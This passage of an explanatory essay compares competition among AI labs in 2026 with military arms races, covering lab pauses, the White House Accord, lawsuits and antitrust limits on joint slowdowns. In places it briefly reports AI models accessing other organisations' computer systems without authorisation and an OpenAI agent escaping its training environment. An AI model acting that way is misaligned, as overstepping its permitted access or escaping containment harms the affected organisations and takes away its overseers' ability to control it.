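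OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic and Google each launched one in the first three days of September, about when OpenAI's first pause was due to end, and OpenAI launched one then too. OpenAI also continued its commercial work during its second pause. On September 29, with its strongest models still on hold, it held its developer conference and announced a range of products, including a new personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

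The two pauses show that a leading firm will give up some training time while its rivals continue. Together they lasted less than four weeks, much shorter than the delays in Gan's model, where a common rule adds more than four years. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop, since another incident could have brought lawsuits and regulation as well as harm to others. If a *New York Times* report that Basu mentions is right, the company acted late, because its leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems.

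Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and less than two weeks after its stock market listing. Investors had already bought the shares, so the news couldn't hurt the sale, though it could still lower the share price.

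The pause is evidence against the simplest explanation of the February rewrite, that Anthropic removed the promise because it had no intention of stopping. The promise still had value, because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, so rivals have less reason to rely on one than on a rule.

### Government tests and the White House Accord

One way to ease a careful firm's fear of losing ground is to make its rivals take the same precautions. In the United States, such arrangements are voluntary. In August 2024 the government's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By August 2026 both companies could choose to undergo a federal review before a launch.

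If every lab waits two weeks for the government's test results, the order of launches stays the same, but a lab that skips the tests gains two weeks on the others. That is almost as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's whole lead in 2025. A voluntary scheme therefore works best when labs expect each other to take part, or when skipping the tests would damage a company's reputation.

The broadest joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers the term. No Chinese developer signed, nor did Microsoft or Amazon.

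The text, quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and release, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
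2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no new legal requirements and no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories said only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

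The clause on hacking responds to real incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The third layer could also help with the race, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to hold back together when they can quickly detect a rival that doesn't. But the Accord's auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended. They don't have to judge whether the controls are strict enough, or tell other companies how fast a lab is moving.

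The Accord also doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. Its opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Anthropic had argued in February that a company can't keep the overall risk low by being careful with its own models if others are careless. Basu writes that Amodei signed the Accord anyway but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

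In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would go much further, requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators working inside companies. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic wasn't pushing hard enough for regulation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is due to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

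## How competition between firms differs from a military race

Congress could impose the speed limits that Amodei wants because Anthropic and its main rivals all operate under American law, whereas no legislature can bind both the United States and China. People who call the competition between AI firms an arms race usually mean that it is fast and dangerous, and they may be right. But the term also suggests that the competitors can stop only by winning or signing a treaty, which isn't true of companies.

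### What an arms race is

In an arms race, two or more states build up military strength in response to each other. From 1897 to 1914, for example, Germany expanded its navy and Britain responded by building more and bigger battleships. An arms race can happen even if neither side wants a war. In 1950, the political scientist John Herz described the "security dilemma", in which a state that arms only to protect itself looks like a threat to its neighbours, so they arm too and no state becomes safer. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and the weapons for each are hard to tell apart.

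The best-known mathematical model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who studied the causes of war. If x and y are the two sides' arms, then each year:

change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = lx − by + h

The numbers k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds each side back. Each side also adds a fixed amount, g or h, for reasons that don't depend on the other's current strength, such as an old grievance. Arms level off if a × b is greater than k × l, and otherwise grow without limit.

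Suppose two identical states start with no arms. Each year, each state adds $10 billion of arms whatever happens, and gives up a fifth of the arms it already has because of their cost. Each also adds arms in response to the other's stock, at 10 cents per dollar in the stable case and 30 cents in the runaway case.

| Year | Arms per side, stable case | Arms per side, runaway case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
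| 5 | $41 billion | $61 billion |
| 10 | $65 billion | $159 billion |
| 20 | $88 billion | $573 billion |
| 50 | $99 billion | $11,639 billion |

One state reacting less strongly can be enough to keep the race from escalating without limit. If one side responds to each dollar of its rival's arms with 30 cents and the other responds with 10, their arms level off at $500 billion and $300 billion. Richardson didn't think governments had to behave like this. He wrote that the equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think.

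For AI firms, x and y in the model can stand for each firm's spending on compute. The reaction term then comes from lost customers, and it can be negative, since a firm that falls far behind may give up and spend less. The fixed term is what a firm would invest anyway because its founders believe in the technology.

The cost term changes most, because weapons rarely pay for themselves, while a better model brings in revenue and investors. If a firm has no rivals (k = 0) and every dollar of compute earns enough to buy another 10 cents' worth each year, its spending follows exactly the path in the runaway column. Rapid growth in AI spending is therefore poor evidence of a race, because a profitable monopolist could produce the same figures.

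The security dilemma, in which a state can't tell whether a rival is arming for attack or defence, doesn't fit firms very well either. OpenAI doesn't have to guess why Google built a new model, because Google obviously wants OpenAI's customers. The nearest parallel is a lab that enters the market to make AI safer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to be more careful, but their company still became a competitor to OpenAI.

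### The two kinds of race compared

| | AI firms | States in an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | A few large companies, which start-ups can join | A few governments, which can't easily leave |
| The prize | Revenue, investment and perhaps a lasting lead in AI | Security, territory and influence |
| Whether several can win | Yes, several firms can share a market | Both can be secure, but only one can be stronger |
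| Staff | May resign and join a rival | Risk prison if they take secrets to a rival |
| Customers and investors | Can take their money elsewhere | Taxpayers have to keep paying |
| Secrecy | Firms hide methods but show products | States may hide weapons or exaggerate them |
| Who bears the harm | Users and the public, mostly through accidents and misuse | Whole populations, mostly through war |
| Authority above them | Courts, regulators and legislatures | None that can reliably enforce a decision |

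Secrecy makes it easier for states to race against a threat that doesn't exist. In the 1960 US presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was well ahead. During the Second World War, American scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but work on the American bomb continued.

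A lab that overestimates a rival's next model usually finds out within months, when the rival releases it. Researchers who change employers also carry knowledge between labs. These corrections weaken as labs keep their strongest models for internal use, because a lab must then guess at its rivals' abilities, much as a government does in a military race.

The source of the harm also differs. A missile is dangerous because it works as intended, and its owner can keep it safe for decades by not firing it. Most of the dangers in the race between AI firms come from systems that fail, that their developers can't control or that criminals misuse, so a company could cause a disaster even if it had no enemies.

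### What second place is worth

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in her *TIME* essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that racing may not benefit even the developer that races. She compares AI developers to people on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. They can all reach it by walking carefully. One considers sprinting because someone else might sprint less carefully, but if the ice breaks, everyone drowns.

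An example with invented numbers shows when she is right. Two equally good firms can each be careful or sprint. Finishing first is worth 100 to a firm, coming second is worth 40, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The chance of disaster is 10% if both are careful, 40% if one sprints and 60% if both do. A lone sprinter always finishes first. One firm can then expect:

| | Rival is careful | Rival sprints |
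|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 63 | 24 |
| Firm sprints | 60 | 28 |

If the rival is careful, the firm does better by being careful too, even though sprinting would guarantee it first place. It should sprint only if it thinks the rival is more than 43% likely to sprint. If the risk of disaster when both sprint were 70% instead of 60%, the bottom right figure would fall to 21, and the firm should be careful whatever its rival did.

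Second place is worth less in many military races than in competition between firms. A state that expects its rival to conquer it might value second place at nothing. The same calculation then gives it 45 for being careful and 60 for sprinting if its rival is careful, and 0 for being careful and 20 for sprinting if its rival sprints, so sprinting is better either way. With the original risks, a firm facing a careful rival does better by being careful too, as long as second place is worth more than a third of first.

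For AI firms, second place has so far been worth a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI both took in billions of dollars in the third quarter of 2026, and the lead has changed hands often. But a firm that expected the first very powerful system to end the contest would value second place less. Grace's argument also depends on the competitors recognising the danger, because those who think the risk is small will race.

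### What the word "race" does

In the example, a firm should be careful if it puts the chance that its rival will sprint at 30%, but should sprint if it puts the chance at 50%. The technology and the prize can be the same in both cases, so talk of a race could start one by making each side expect the other to sprint.

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh gave an early warning about describing AI development as a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the danger of this language from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. The language alone could discourage careful discussion and make cooperation look naive. An actual race could lead developers to neglect safety, and a victory could concentrate power in one group. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh preferred to describe AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone. They argued for this view without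 measuring these effects, and nobody appears to have tested whether lab managers make different decisions when people call their work a race.

Heather Roff argues in *The Frame Problem* (2019) that "arms race" is inaccurate even for competition between countries. AI is a broad collection of techniques, many of them civilian, so countries that invest in it aren't necessarily building up weapons against each other. Treating all of it as military could make governments more hostile than the facts justify.

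Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, came to a similar conclusion about the armed forces. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. But he still thought the competition was dangerous, because militaries that believed they were in a race might cut corners on testing, and automated weapons could speed up fighting until people no longer controlled it.

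Scharre has also compared such weapons to automated share trading, where programs that react to each other can crash a market within minutes. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too far, but a war has no outside authority that can pause the fighting.

Critics of the term "arms race" can go too far, since competition between AI firms can be dangerous even if the term is wrong. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses military and corporate races together because both reward people who take risks that a careful competitor would avoid. Its military examples include states that might risk catastrophe to avoid defeat. One of its corporate examples is Boeing, which rushed out the 737 Max because of competition from Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

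After the 737 Max's second crash, in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the plane, and American airlines couldn't fly it again until late 2020. The regulators acted too late to save the passengers who died. But they stopped every airline at once and Boeing had to obey, whereas no regulator had such power over the Soviet Union's missiles.

### Asking a court to stop the labs

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The groups, which include Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, accuse the companies of taking an "unlawful path to disaster" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They cite attacks by AI systems on other organisations' computers and warnings by the companies' own leaders. Amodei, for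 instance, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- building AI that improves itself
- trying to create AGI or superintelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
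- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may lose control of.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers interference with public health and safety.

The groups may find it hard to win. Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, which is presumably why these groups say they had to divert resources from other work. Hacking into a computer is already illegal, so a judge could forbid a company to deploy systems that do it without going far beyond existing law. No existing law clearly forbids a company to develop a more intelligent machine, and an executive's estimate of a danger doesn't prove that any particular product is unsafe. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of November 13.

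Florida has made a narrower request, aimed only at OpenAI. In September, its attorney general asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing. This is weak evidence that the lawsuit caused the pause, because OpenAI has also said it stopped after an agent escaped its training environment.

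Even if the nonprofits lose, their suit shows that someone outside the industry can ask a judge to stop the leading American labs at the same time. A court order to stop would remove the usual objection to pausing, that a firm that stops alone will lose its place to a domestic rival. But it wouldn't directly bind developers in China or cover Microsoft and Amazon, which aren't defendants.

### When firms may not agree to slow down

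States can legally agree to limit their weapons. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan fixed the total tonnage of their battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3 and agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years. If three competing American shipbuilders had signed such an agreement, prosecutors could have charged them criminally under antitrust law.

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how it could apply to AI. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because the companies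 would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

Felstead discusses a pause scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Labs test their models for dangerous abilities, and when one model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves:

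| Form of pause | Legal risk | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Others may carry on |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which can trigger a pause | Intermediate | One lab's failed test still limits another's output |
| The labs sign a formal agreement | High, because a court may condemn it outright | Lawyers may advise against signing |

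Competitors will trust a pause only if it includes notices, inspections and penalties for cheating. Those features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Arguing that the pause is for safety may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1970s a society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI may be different, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company would have to make that argument in court, perhaps for years, and might have to pay three times the damages if it lost. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

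On September 18, 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to September 12, when Amodei called for a joint slowdown and the leaders of the other three labs publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

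Companies' public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, unless they also settled on what each of them would do. The suit still gives their lawyers a reason to keep safety discussions short and vague. Within eight weeks, different plaintiffs had sued most of the same companies, some alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and others that they had failed to stop.

Amodei had expected the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work on shared safety requirements. Both could be right, because labs face much less legal risk when they exchange test methods than when they exchange promises to delay a product.

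The request met hostility. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He feared that the regulations would keep out new competitors, but was giving a personal opinion, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse.

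Suspicion of safety agreements between companies is reasonable, because an agreement to delay a dangerous model and an agreement to protect profits can both result in fewer products, and industries have used safety as an excuse before. A genuine safety agreement should specify the danger, let an outsider assess it, and end when the companies have dealt with it. It shouldn't cover prices or products that don't pose the danger.

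For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether AI firms need special protection. Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law, but many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. The experts were anonymous and the lobby chose them, so their answers don't measure opinion across the field.

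Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required every frontier lab to stop when its models reached a specified level of danger, the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. When he wrote in June 2026, nothing suggested that such a law was near. It may be more likely now because the Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, won back Congress in November.

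### Different remedies for firms and states

A government can make a company pay for the harm it causes, require a licence before it trains a powerful model, or forbid it to release a model that outside testers haven't examined. These remedies work only if an authority above the competitors can enforce them. States rarely submit to such an authority, and their courts generally won't hear damages claims against a foreign government's armed forces.

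States therefore rely on treaties, and a treaty lasts only while each side thinks the other is keeping to it. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find AI harder to check. A developer can copy a model in minutes, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a weapon or answering customers' questions.

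Congress could choose the wrong remedies if it confuses market competition with a military race. If it treats domestic firms as armies, it may reject ordinary product testing as a kind of disarmament. If it treats China as another market competitor, it may expect American liability law to restrain developers that American courts can't reach.

Domestic remedies also take time, though usually less than treaties. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A regulator that needs two years to write a testing rule may finish after the models the rule was meant for are obsolete.

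Some proposals for firms need both kinds of remedy. Anthropic has said that a useful pause would have to include well-resourced labs in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. A court or licensing agency could enforce the pause on American labs, but extending it to other countries would require inspectors and patient negotiation, as an arms treaty does.

### Where the two races merge

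Governments increasingly treat AI firms as military assets, which is the clearest objection to separating the two races. The best example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. That label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage the military.

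In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government's measures against Anthropic, including its designation as a supply chain risk, were unlawful retaliation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security. The government had also told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lin blocked these measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

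A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court based its decision on a broad reading of a federal supply chain security law. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

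The dispute supports the objection in one way, because a government that wanted an advantage over foreign rivals pressed a firm to drop its limits. Military competition can therefore weaken a company's safeguards even when no other company is involved. But Anthropic had more options than a general who refused a similar order would have had. It was able to refuse, challenge the government in court and keep selling to other customers, and it sold shares to the public two months after losing the appeal.

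Governments also draw firms into their rivalry by controlling chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, to slow military and commercial work there. The rules help American labs against Chinese competitors, but chip makers lose some customers. They also give China's government a reason to build its own chip industry, the kind of response Richardson's reaction term describes.

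Companies appeal to the military race when it suits them. In its March 2025 proposals for the US government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and warned that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking. President Trump also wants American labs to stay ahead of China.

The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Suppose American labs are six months ahead of Chinese labs, and Congress requires the American labs to test every new model for two more weeks. Their releases come two weeks later, but the delay needn't grow with each model, because the labs can train the next one during the tests. The argument is much stronger against a long slowdown in training, such as the extra four years in Gan's common rule, because a six-month lead would run out long before the slowdown ended.

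The firms' closest rivals have also been American. On Arena in March 2026, the top four US labs scored closer to each other than to the best Chinese lab. A US lab that shortens its tests by a week is therefore more likely to be trying to beat another US lab than a Chinese one.

Governments may come to see competition between AI firms as a military race, whether or not it is one. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. If the US government took direct control of the labs, researchers would probably need security clearances and find it harder to join a competitor, and generals would have more influence than customers.

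In late 2026, researchers still change employers, several firms still make money at once, and Congress could still bind every American lab with one law. That last point is the most important difference from an arms race, and it doesn't depend on the firms' goodwill. But an American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. As Chinese models improve, such a law can do less about the total danger, and the competition between firms will increasingly also need the remedies of a military race.
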